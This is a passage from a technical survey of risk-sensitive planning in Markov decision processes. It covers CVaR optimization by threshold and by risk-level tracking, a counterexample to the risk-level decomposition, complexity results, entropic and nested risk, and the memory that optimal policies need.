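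In the example, the CVaR is $(0.05 \cdot 0 + 0.05 \cdot 10)/0.1 = 5$. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of 0, the VaR would still be 10, but the CVaR would fall to −495.

### A formula with a threshold

This definition is awkward for planning because $v$ depends on the policy. The equivalent formula in the earlier table of risk measures replaces $v$ with a free threshold $b$. Let

$$g(b) = b - \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)^+\big],$$

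where $(x)^+$ means $\max(x,0)$, so the expectation is the average shortfall below $b$. If $b$ increases slightly, the first term grows at rate 1 and the average shortfall grows at rate $\Pr(R<b)$. Hence $g$ rises while $\Pr(R<b)$ is below $\alpha$ and falls once it is above $\alpha$, which puts the maximum at $b=v$. The average shortfall there is $\Pr(R<v)\,(v - \mathbb{E}[R \mid R<v])$, and substituting this into $g(v)$ gives the definition above. Therefore $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b g(b)$. In the example, $g(5) = 2.5$, $g(10) = 5$ and $g(12) = -13$.

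A planner who maximizes CVaR now has two maximizations, over policies and over $b$, and can do them in either order:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac1\alpha \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott based an algorithm on this in 2011. For a fixed $b$, the inner problem is to minimize the expected shortfall below a known threshold. Bellman's recurrence can solve it once the state includes the running total. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a short proof. They give each step a penalty equal to the change in shortfall it causes. The penalties add up to the final shortfall minus the initial one, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP on the augmented state. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic and depends on the history only through the running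 total.

One table can serve all thresholds if the state stores the distance $y$ still missing to the threshold instead of the total:

$$W_h(s,y) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{h+1}\big(s',\, y - r_h(s,a)\big), \qquad W_{H+1}(s,y) = (y)^+.$$

From a start state $s_0$, the planner then picks the $b$ that maximizes $b - W_1(s_0,b)/\alpha$. It only needs to check totals that a run can produce, because each policy's $g$ is piecewise linear with corners at those totals. It should check all of them, because the maximum of $g$ over several policies can have multiple peaks even though each policy's $g$ has only one, and a local search may stop at a lower peak.

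An MDP from Hau and colleagues illustrates the method with $\alpha = 0.5$. The process starts in a left or a right state with equal probability. The right state gives a reward of 10. In the left state, the planner can choose a reward of 0 or a gamble that yields $-50$ with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The table lists $g(b)$ for each choice.

| Threshold $b$ | Accept 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
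| −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | 0 | −14 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

The highest entry is 0, so the planner should decline the gamble. The gamble raises the expected total from 5 to 25, but its CVaR is −14.

### The cost of the running total

With whole-number rewards between 0 and $K$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, there are at most $HK+1$ possible total rewards, so the algorithm takes pseudo-polynomial time. Rounding the rewards makes the running time polynomial. If the planner rounds every reward down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$, each total falls by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the CVaR of every policy. The best policy for the rounded rewards therefore has a CVaR within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

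The earlier MDP has 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it has about 2,000 possible distances to the threshold, and filling the table takes about 12 million multiplications. This number doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so planning for the worst millionth of runs takes no more work than planning for the worst half.

The threshold formula can also express a CVaR constraint. A policy has a CVaR of at least $c$ exactly when some threshold $b$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[(b-R)^+] \le \alpha(b-c)$. For a fixed $b$, this adds one linear inequality to the occupancy program over states and running totals. A planner that allows randomized policies can therefore maximize expected reward under a CVaR constraint by solving one linear program per threshold.

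### Tracking a risk level instead

The rival method starts from a second formula for CVaR, its dual. Imagine an opponent who reweights the possible outcomes to make the average as low as possible, but may multiply no probability by more than $1/\alpha$. If outcome $\omega$ has probability $q(\omega)$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_\xi \Big\{ \sum_\omega \xi(\omega)\,R(\omega) \;:\; \xi(\omega) \le \frac{q(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for all } \omega \Big\},$$

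where $\xi$ ranges over probability distributions. In the example with totals 0 and 10, the opponent can raise the probability of 0 from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives an average of 5 again.

The opponent can work in stages, first reweighting the next states and then the outcomes that follow each of them. If state $s$ has probability $p_s$ and the opponent gives it weight $\zeta_s$, the allowance left for the outcomes after $s$ corresponds to a new risk level $\alpha\zeta_s/p_s$. For a fixed policy this leads to an exact decomposition, which Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler published in 2016:

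$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s/p_s}(R \mid s), \qquad \alpha\zeta_s \le p_s.$$

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this idea into a planning algorithm. The algorithm adds the current risk level to the state and picks the action with the highest value for each combination of the two. According to Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, the method appealed to researchers because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of risk levels works for every problem, whereas the range of a running total depends on the rewards. The method also seemed to produce the optimal policies for all starting levels from a single table.

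### The counterexample

The algorithm moves the choice of action inside the opponent's minimization, so it computes $\min_\zeta \max_\pi$ instead of $\max_\pi \min_\zeta$. The first can be larger because the planner can respond to the opponent's weights. In the MDP with the gamble, let $\zeta$ be the weight on the left state. Since $\alpha$ and $p_s$ are both 0.5, $\zeta$ is also the new risk level there. Accepting 0 is worth $10 - 10\zeta$ overall, and gambling is worth the larger of $10 - 60\zeta$ and $90\zeta - 50$.

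| Weight $\zeta$ on the left state | Accept 0 | Gamble | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the planner always accepts 0, the opponent chooses $\zeta = 1$ and the value is 0. If the planner always gambles, the opponent chooses $\zeta = 0.4$ and the value is −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, which matches the result of the threshold method. The risk-level method instead takes the lowest entry in the last column, which is 4. No policy achieves this value, because the planner would have to accept 0 when $\zeta$ is below 0.6 and gamble when it is above, but $\zeta$ is only used to compute an average and cannot be observed during a run. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, since the answer is 4 even with a continuum of them.

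In this example only the value is wrong, but Hau and colleagues give another in which the policy is wrong too. The right state now pays 200, and the left state offers three actions: a safe one that pays 0, a moderate gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a bold gamble whose reported values correspond to losing 600 with probability 1/4 and winning 600 otherwise. At level 0.5 the moderate gamble is the best action, with a CVaR of 50, but the risk-level method does not choose it at any level. The method reports a value of 100 and selects one of the other two actions, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. Increasing the stakes of the bold gamble makes the loss arbitrarily large, and the method fails on variants of the example at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

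Hau and colleagues list several papers that had by then extended the method or relied on the mistaken claim that it was optimal, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

### Where the extra value comes from

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to how the method evaluates individual policies. For deterministic policies that depend on the state and the tracked risk level, they proved that the method can overestimate a policy's CVaR but never underestimates it.

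In the example with three actions, the method's policy takes the safe action in the left state if the risk level is at most 0.5 and the bold gamble if it is higher. Starting from level 0.5, the computation leaves the weights of the two states unchanged, so the tracked level in the left state stays at 0.5 and the planner takes the safe action there in an actual run. The total is then 0 or 200 with equal probability, and the worst half of the runs all earn 0. The computation would find this value only if the opponent put all its weight on the left state, but that would raise the risk level there to 1, where the policy takes the bold gamble. The computation therefore never evaluates the safe action under the opponent's strongest reweighting, and it returns 100 instead of 0.

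A policy's true CVaR can be obtained by reweighting its complete runs, possibly in more than one way. Godbout and Durand show that the computed value is correct if and only if, for at least one such reweighting, the planner can assign risk levels along the runs that both produce the weights step by step and lead the policy to the actions it took. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition, so the decomposition evaluates such policies exactly.

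The risk-level method could have chosen the optimal action. A policy that takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe option at lower levels has a computed value of 50, which is also its true CVaR. The method rejects this policy because the other policy's inflated value is higher.

No single table covers all starting levels either. The next table gives the true CVaR of each action in the same example.

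| Starting level | Safe | Moderate gamble | Bold gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 |

Each row has a different best action, but when the planner takes the best action for its starting level, the tracked level in the left state is 0.5 in all three cases. A single policy for all three starting levels would have to prescribe three different actions for the same state and risk level. Godbout and Durand therefore advise planning for one starting level at a time, as the threshold method does. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy can be represented in terms of risk levels in a way that the method evaluates correctly.

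### What survives

The threshold method is unaffected because it exchanges two maximizations, which is always valid. The dual decomposition also remains a valid way to evaluate a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the tracked level. Hau and colleagues show that the analogous published method for entropic value-at-risk, a more conservative risk measure than CVaR, can be wrong even for a fixed policy.

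For VaR, tracking a risk level does find the optimum. The decomposition is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\zeta\, \min_s\, \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R \mid s), \qquad \alpha\zeta_s \le p_s.$$

Here $\zeta$ is chosen to benefit the planner. VaR allows the planner to disregard a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs, and $\zeta$ divides this allowance among the next states, much as McMahan's planner allocates failure probabilities. The policy and $\zeta$ are both chosen by maximization, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter.

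In the MDP with a single gamble, take $\alpha = 0.25$. The planner can give the entire allowance to the left state, where it covers half of the runs. The planner can then disregard the 40% of gambles that lose 50, so the gamble counts as 100. The right state counts as 10, and the VaR is the smaller number, 10. Accepting 0 instead of the gamble would give a VaR of 0. Hau and colleagues extend the recursion to longer horizons and prove that it yields an optimal deterministic policy. VaR remains hard to compute because the hardness results for quantiles still apply.

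### Complexity by payoff

The complexity of optimizing CVaR depends mainly on whether a run's payoff is one of a short list of values or accumulates step by step. In the table below, policies may randomize and depend on history, and all input numbers are in binary. In the finite-horizon row, the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP.

| Payoff | CVaR of one payoff | CVaR constraints on several payoffs |
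|---|---|---|
| One reward, collected at the first target reached | Polynomial | NP-complete; polynomial if the number of payoffs is fixed |
| Long-run average | Polynomial | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Sum over a finite horizon | Pseudo-polynomial, PP-hard | NP-hard |
| Sum up to a goal, no negative weights | Exponential time, PP-hard | NP-hard |

The results in the top two rows are from Křetínský and Meggendorfer. When a run collects a single reward, its payoff is one of the finitely many target rewards, and so is the VaR. The planner can therefore try every possible VaR $t$. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ending in target $s$, which the flow equations determine, and let $u_s$ be the part of that probability that belongs to the worst fraction $\alpha$. For a given $t$, the planner solves

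$$\max \frac1\alpha \sum_s u_s r_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s u_s = \alpha, \quad u_s = \begin{cases} x_s & \text{if } r_s < t,\\ 0 & \text{if } r_s > t, \end{cases} \quad 0 \le u_s \le x_s \text{ if } r_s = t.$$

The last condition is the split at the boundary from the definition of CVaR. The planner solves one linear program per target reward, so the total time is polynomial. It can also add limits on the expectation and the VaR of the same payoff. Long-run averages reduce to this case because the planner can treat the best average in each region where a run can settle as the reward for ending there.

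### Why several constraints are harder

The problem can still be solved in polynomial time with limits on several expected payoffs, because mixing two policies mixes their expected payoffs in the same proportion. A mixture can, however, have a lower CVaR than either policy. Suppose one action pays 5 for certain and another pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At level 0.2, both have a CVaR of 5. If the planner tosses a fair coin between them, the worst 20% of runs consist of 5% that earn 0 and 15% that earn 5, so the CVaR drops to 3.75. Every other mixture also falls below 5. Requiring a CVaR of at least 5 forces the planner to choose one action without randomizing.

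Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this to encode 3SAT. One of the formula's variables is picked at random, and the planner declares it true or false. Half of the runs then continue to a copy of the two actions above, where "true" leads to one action and "false" to the other. This copy gives a reward specific to that variable, and a CVaR constraint on the reward prevents the planner from mixing the two answers. The other half of the runs move to a random clause that the declared value satisfies and collect a reward specific to that clause. For each clause, another constraint requires the expected reward, which is the CVaR at level 1, to be large enough that some run must reach the clause. All the constraints can hold together only if one assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

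The proof uses one payoff for each variable and each clause. For single-reward payoffs, the planner can try all combinations of VaRs in polynomial time if the number of payoffs is fixed. For several long-run averages, the problem is NP-hard, but Křetínský and Meggendorfer's algorithm places it only in PSPACE. They conjecture that the VaRs never need more than polynomially many digits, which would make the problem NP-complete. Adding VaR constraints raises their upper bound to exponential space.

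### Totals that accumulate until a goal

Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives two exponential-time algorithms for costs that accumulate until a goal, one based on linear programming and one on value iteration. Both use a simple fact about the slowest runs. Let every step cost 1, and let $n$ be the VaR of the cost, so that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs need more than $n$ steps. The average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is then

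$$n + \frac1\alpha \sum_s p_n(s)\,e(s),$$

where $p_n(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ after $n$ steps and $e(s)$ is the expected remaining cost from there. For the commuter who always waits for the train, 1% of trips are still under way after 40 minutes and need another 3.33 on average, which gives the earlier figure of $40 + 0.01 \cdot 3.33/0.05 = 40.7$ minutes.

Once a run's cost has passed the VaR, the planner should minimize the expected remaining cost. Before that point, it should aim to finish most runs early and leave the late ones in states near the goal. Minimizing the VaR first and then the tail does not always minimize the CVaR. Meggendorfer gives an example at level 0.15 in which one action has the better expectation and VaR, but the other has the better CVaR.

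The algorithms take exponential time because the VaR can be exponentially large, as in the earlier chain where every step either succeeds or sends the process back to the start. Meggendorfer nevertheless found that a prototype was practical on several models of moderate size.

For nonnegative rewards, *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) stores the running total up to a bound $K$, above which the planner's actions no longer affect the CVaR, and then applies the algorithm for single-reward payoffs to the enlarged MDP. The paper describes this method as pseudo-polynomial, but $K$ may have to be exponential in the number of states for chains like the one above, so Piribauer and Baier describe the problem as solvable in exponential time.

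A lower bound follows from the result of Baier, Piribauer and Starke that evaluating a penalty on the expected shortfall is PP-hard, even for Markov chains without loops. Given such a chain with total $R$ and a threshold $b$, add a branch that ends immediately with a total of exactly $b$ with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters the chain. At level 1/2, the VaR of the new total can be taken as $b$, so by the threshold formula its CVaR is

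$$b - 2 \cdot \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)^+\big] = b - \mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)^+\big].$$

Comparing the expected shortfall with a given number reduces to comparing this CVaR with a given number, so evaluating CVaR is PP-hard even when there are no actions to choose.

This leaves a wide gap between PP-hardness and exponential time for planning until a goal. Piribauer and Baier cite PSPACE-hardness proofs for two related problems. In one, the planner maximizes the expected total over only the runs that reach the goal. In the other, all other runs count as zero. These proofs do not carry over directly to CVaR, where the runs that count are determined by the ranking of their totals rather than by the goal. If weights can be negative, no exponential-time algorithm is known, and finding one would solve the Positivity problem, which remains open.

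## Risk measures that keep step-by-step planning: entropic and nested risk

A planner that optimizes variance, quantiles or static CVaR must track the total reward so far. Entropic and nested risk do not require this. Under entropic risk, past rewards cancel out when the planner compares later choices. Nested risk adjusts for risk at every step instead of measuring the risk of the total reward.

### Why past rewards cancel

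The entropic risk measure, $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) = -\tfrac1\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$, approaches the mean total as $\beta$ goes to 0 and the worst possible total as $\beta$ grows. Maximizing it means minimizing $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$. If the planner has already collected $x$ and will collect a further $y$, then

$$e^{-\beta(x+y)} = e^{-\beta x}\, e^{-\beta y}.$$

The factor $e^{-\beta x}$ multiplies every remaining option equally, so it cannot change which option is best. Howard and Matheson used this in 1972 to plan for entropic risk in MDPs. With $n$ steps left, the lowest expected exponential is

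$$W_n(s) = \min_a\, e^{-\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{n-1}(s'), \qquad W_0(s) = 1.$$

This takes about as much work as Bellman's recurrence. Some deterministic Markov policy is again optimal, even among policies that randomize or use the whole history.

Suppose the driver choosing between the ring road and the town road has $\beta = 0.2$ per minute. The reward is minus the travel time in minutes, so a trip of $m$ minutes contributes $e^{0.2m}$.

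- At the north bridge, 10 minutes remain, which gives $e^2 = 7.4$.
- At the south bridge, the motorway gives $e^4 = 54.6$ and the ferry $0.4e^2 + 0.6e^6 = 245$, so the driver takes the motorway.
- At the start, the ring road gives $e^1(\tfrac12 \cdot 7.4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 54.6) = 84.2$ and the town road $e^{2.4} \cdot e^2 = 81.5$.

The driver chooses the town road, which always takes 22 minutes, because the ring road has an entropic risk of $\log(84.2)/0.2 = 22.2$ minutes, even though it averages 20. Under the 24-minute deadline, the right choice at the south bridge depended on the time elapsed. With entropic risk, 5 elapsed minutes multiply both 54.6 and 245 by $e$, so the motorway is still the better choice.

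For small $\beta$, entropic risk is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023, *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*). At $\beta = 0.1$, this approximation gives 21.25 minutes for the ring road, and the exact figure is 21.2. But unlike the variance-penalized planner, a planner who maximizes entropic risk never turns down free reward after good luck, because a higher total reward $R$ always lowers $e^{-\beta R}$.

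*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) states that entropic risk is the only nonlinear measure of the total that has this recursion. Its main drawback is that $\beta$ is hard to choose. $\beta$ has units, so a driver who switches from minutes to seconds must divide it by 60, and no value of $\beta$ corresponds directly to "the worst 5% of trips".

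### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

Scaling a reward by $c$ has the same effect as scaling the risk aversion:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(cX) = c\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta c}(X).$$

Discounting multiplies rewards at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the planner treats them with risk aversion $\beta\gamma^t$. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, derive the resulting recursion,

$$v_t(s) = \max_a\, \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}\big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, v_{t+1}(s') \big).$$

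Suppose a planner in a single state chooses at every step between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2.5 with equal probability. The gamble is better when the effective risk aversion is below about 0.33. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the planner takes the certain reward for the first eleven steps and gambles at every step after that. Because the best action changes with time, no stationary policy is optimal, although a deterministic Markov policy is. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Chung and Sobel with a method of this kind from 1987. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) keeps the discounting but looks only for the best stationary policy.

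The time dependence is manageable, because the planner is almost risk-neutral once $\beta\gamma^t$ is small. It can then switch to the stationary policy with the highest expected reward with little loss.

### Stationary policies for undiscounted totals

Without discounting, $\beta$ stays the same at every step. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves that a deterministic stationary policy is then optimal over an infinite horizon if the best value is finite and the MDP is transient, meaning that the process eventually ends under every stationary policy. This result allows both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier ones required all rewards to have the same sign.

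Write $B_a(s,s') = P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta r(s,a,s')}$ for moves between ordinary states, where the reward may now depend on the next state, and $b_a(s)$ for the same product when the process ends. The optimal expected exponential satisfies

$$W(s) = \min_a \Big\{ b_a(s) + \sum_{s'} B_a(s,s')\, W(s') \Big\}.$$

Su and colleagues adapt the three standard algorithms to this equation:

- Value iteration starts from $W = 0$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The values rise toward the solution.
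- Policy iteration solves the linear equations for the current policy, then picks the minimizing action in each state. It needs a starting policy with a finite value, and they know of no practical way to find one.
- The linear program maximizes $\sum_s W(s)$ subject to $W(s) \le b_a(s) + \sum_{s'} B_a(s,s')W(s')$ for every state and action.

The value can be infinitely bad even though every run ends. The commuter who waits for the train is delayed by 3 minutes with probability 0.1 at each attempt, so the expected exponential is a sum over the number of delays in which each term is $0.1\,e^{3\beta}$ times the previous one. Above $\beta = 0.77$ per minute, this factor exceeds 1 and the sum diverges, although the average trip takes only 37.3 minutes.

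Discounting and random termination, which planners often treat as interchangeable, can also have different values under entropic risk. For expected reward, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of ending after every step. Su and colleagues compare the two in an MDP with one state and a reward of −0.2 per step. The discounted total is always −2, so its entropic value is −2 for every $\beta$. If the process ends at random, the mean is also −2, but the total varies, and its entropic value is about −3.7 at $\beta = 0.4$. Using discounting to represent random termination therefore leaves out the risk that the objective is supposed to measure.

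### Comparing sums of exponentials

The coefficients $e^{-\beta r}$ are usually irrational. This matters little when one policy is clearly better, but deciding whether the optimum reaches a given threshold can require comparing two nearly equal sums of exponentials. If the sums are exactly equal, computing more digits cannot prove it without a lower bound on the size of a nonzero difference. Even tiny problems can have irrational values. With 2 in place of $e$ and $\beta = 1$, a total that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has an entropic value of $2 - \log_2 3$.

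Baier and colleagues study this threshold problem for undiscounted totals of nonnegative rewards. The table gives upper bounds for MDPs with rational probabilities, rewards and thresholds. An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients.

| Base of the exponential | Other conditions | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | $\beta$ is a fixed algebraic number | Exponential time |
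| Rational | All numbers in binary | PSPACE |
| Rational | Whole-number rewards; rewards, $\beta$ and threshold small | Polynomial time |

The 2023 paper proved decidability for base $e$ only under Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2025) removed that assumption and obtained the exponential-time bound in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) explains why the conjecture isn't needed for rational inputs. All exponents are then multiples of some fraction $1/D$, so every exponential is a power of the single number $e^{1/D}$, and methods for polynomials suffice.

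Approximating the optimum is easier than computing it exactly. Baier and colleagues compute it to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of digits of accuracy, as long as $\beta$ times the rewards is neither very large nor very small. They leave open whether the PSPACE bound can be improved even for Markov chains, where there is no policy to choose. The difficulty therefore comes from the arithmetic, whereas the knapsack reductions rely on the difficulty of choosing among policies.

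### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces $\beta$ with a risk level $\alpha$ that has the same meaning as in VaR and CVaR:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_{\beta>0} \Big\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) - \frac1\beta \log\frac1\alpha \Big\}.$$

The formula comes from a standard bound on tail probabilities. Since $e^{-\beta(R-z)}$ is at least 1 whenever $R \le z$,

$$\Pr(R \le z) \le e^{\beta z}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big].$$

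The right-hand side equals $\alpha$ when $z$ is the expression in braces. EVaR is the highest guarantee of this type. It never exceeds CVaR, which never exceeds VaR, and it can be much lower than both. In the earlier example with totals of 0 and 10, the VaR is 10, the CVaR is 5, and the EVaR is about 1.15.

To optimize EVaR, the planner maximizes over policies and $\beta$ in either order, so it can solve an entropic problem for each $\beta$ on a grid and keep the best result. Su and colleagues space the grid so that $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ falls by a tolerance $\delta$ from one point to the next. Because $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta$ never increases with $\beta$, no $\beta$ between two grid points can improve on the lower grid point by more than $\delta$. The grid starts where entropic risk is within $\delta$ of the mean and stops once $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ is at most $\delta$.

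For the earlier MDP with 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a grid of roughly 3,700 values is enough when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Each value takes 6,000 multiplications, so the search takes about 22 million, compared with 12 million for the CVaR table. However, the search returns a policy that depends only on the state and the time.

For undiscounted totals in transient MDPs, the optimal EVaR policy is stationary. Su and colleagues tested this on a gambling problem in which the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching 7 units, going broke or choosing to quit. The payoff is the final capital, or −1 if the gambler is broke. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the gambler quits immediately. At 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time but quits when one unit is left, ending with 1 or 7. At 0.7 and 0.9, the gambler plays until reaching 7 or going broke.

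Marthe and colleagues prove that over a finite horizon, a finite set of policies contains an optimal one for every value of $\beta$, with breakpoints where the best policy changes. For the driver there is one breakpoint, at about 0.18 per minute, where the town road becomes better than the ring road. Their algorithm searches over $\beta$ without a fixed grid, using the gap between the best and second-best actions to skip ranges where the best policy cannot change. The planner can then evaluate VaR, CVaR or a threshold probability for each policy in the set and pick the best one.

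### Time consistency

A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Optimal policies for static CVaR may not be time-consistent. In the earlier example with three actions, the plan with the best CVaR at level 0.5 takes the moderate gamble in the left state and has a CVaR of 50. But a planner who recomputes CVaR on reaching that state gets −100 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, and so prefers the safe action. Switching to it would lower the plan's CVaR, measured from the start, from 50 to 0.

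Entropic risk passes the test because $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)$ equals the entropic risk of the next step's entropic values. EVaR does not pass in general because a planner who recomputes it midway may pick a different $\beta$. The planner has to keep the $\beta$ chosen at the start.

Time consistency also depends on how the planner evaluates the later stages. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that any policy that no other policy uniformly beats can be made time-consistent by a suitable choice of risk measures for the later stages. In the three-action example, a natural choice is to keep the threshold of 200 from the original CVaR calculation. The expected shortfall in the left state is then 150 for the moderate gamble and 200 for each alternative, so the planner keeps the original plan.

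### Nested risk measures

Nested risk measures make the objective time-consistent by replacing the expectation in Bellman's recurrence with a one-step risk measure $\rho$, so that $v_n(s) = \max_a \{ r(s,a) + \rho(v_{n-1}(s')) \}$. Andrzej Ruszczyński established this risk-averse version in 2010. If $\rho$ is CVaR, the result is called nested or iterated CVaR. Each update sorts the next states by value and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$, without needing a running total or exponentials. Planning over a horizon of polynomial length therefore takes polynomial time.

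The drawback of nesting is that the value no longer describes the total reward. Suppose each of two steps earns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The total is 0 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.81. The worst 10% of runs average 9, which is the static CVaR. Nested CVaR counts each step as 0, so its value is 0, although the total is 0 in only 1% of runs. A nested planner would therefore choose a sure total of 5 over these two steps, which average 18. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) has a similar case, in which a nested planner at level 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

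If a single draw decided the same total, the nested value would be 9 instead of 0. Nested CVaR thus depends on when uncertainty resolves as well as on the distribution of the total. Choosing a different one-step measure does not generally help. Shapiro and Li cite proofs that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, just the expectation and the worst case can be split into steps of the same kind. Coherent risk measures include CVaR and EVaR but not entropic risk.

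Long horizons make the pessimism worse. The commuter's train is delayed with probability 0.1 at every attempt, so the worst 5% of outcomes at each attempt are all delays. Nested CVaR at level 0.05 therefore counts a delay at every attempt and gives waiting an infinitely bad value, although the slowest 5% of trips average 40.7 minutes. Su and colleagues use an MDP of this form to refute a published claim that nested CVaR is always finite when the process is certain to end.

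Marthe and colleagues compared policies in a ten-step inventory problem where 20 policies covered the whole range of $\beta$. The middle columns show the number of runs per million whose total is at most the given share of the highest achievable mean. Each column uses the nested policy that optimizes the nested version of its criterion.

| Policy | At most 1/4 of best mean | At most 1/2 of best mean | CVaR at level 0.05 |
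|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 entropic policies | 13 | 3,260 | 32.5 |
| Highest mean | 111 | 5,730 | 31.5 |
| Nested | 1,540 | 1,000,000 | 30.0 |
| Optimal, using the running total | 0.6 | 785 | not reported |

The nested policies do worse than a policy that ignores risk. The entropic policies do better, but for low thresholds they still do much worse than a planner that keeps a running total can.

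Papers defend nested risk for different reasons. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) chooses it mainly because it is time-consistent and has a simple recursion. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) cites Ruszczyński's proof that, under certain conditions, every time-consistent measure of the risk of a cost sequence has a nested form. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) accepts both advantages but calls nested measures hard to interpret.

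Nested CVaR does have a precise meaning if the planner distrusts the model. In the dual formula for CVaR, an opponent may multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. Nested CVaR lets the opponent do this at every step, so it equals the lowest expected total reward when the model may understate each transition probability by up to that factor. In the two-step example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the opponent raises the probability of earning nothing from 10% to 100% at both steps, which is far too pessimistic if the 10% is reliable. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the opponent could raise it only to 11.1%, a reasonable allowance for error in an estimate from limited data.

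## How much randomization and memory optimal policies need

Entropic and nested risk require no record of past rewards. Most of the other criteria require one, and several also require the planner to randomize. The table shows what an optimal policy may need beyond the current state. "Clock" means the policy depends on the time. The entries describe the worst case, and many MDPs need less.

| Objective and payoff | Must it randomize? | Memory |
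|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, finite horizon | no | clock |
| Expected reward, discounted | no | none |
| Expected-cost limits, one common discount factor | yes | none |
| Expected-cost limit, long-run average | yes | result of one toss at the start |
| Strict budget, finite horizon | no | clock and running cost |
| Chance constraint on total cost, finite horizon | yes | clock and running cost |
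| Highest VaR or CVaR, finite horizon | no | clock and running total |
| Highest CVaR, single reward or long-run average | no | none |
| The same with a required mean | yes | at most one bit, updated at random |
| Variance limit, finite horizon | yes | clock and running total |
| Variance penalty, nonnegative rewards until a goal | no | running total up to a bound |
| Several percentile constraints, nonnegative sums until a goal | yes | exponentially many memory states |
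| Several percentile constraints, long-run averages of several weights | yes | unlimited |
| Entropic risk, finite horizon or discounted | no | clock |
| Entropic risk, undiscounted, process sure to end | no | none |
| Nested risk, finite horizon | no | clock |

### Coins, totals and histories under a variance limit

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use three tiny MDPs to show what each extra ability is worth when the variance of the total is limited.

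- **A coin.** The planner makes one decision. The first action pays 0 for certain, and the second has a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may be at most 1/2, a deterministic planner has to take the first action and earns nothing. A planner who takes the second action with probability $p$ has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $2p - p^2$, which stays within the limit up to $p \approx 0.29$.
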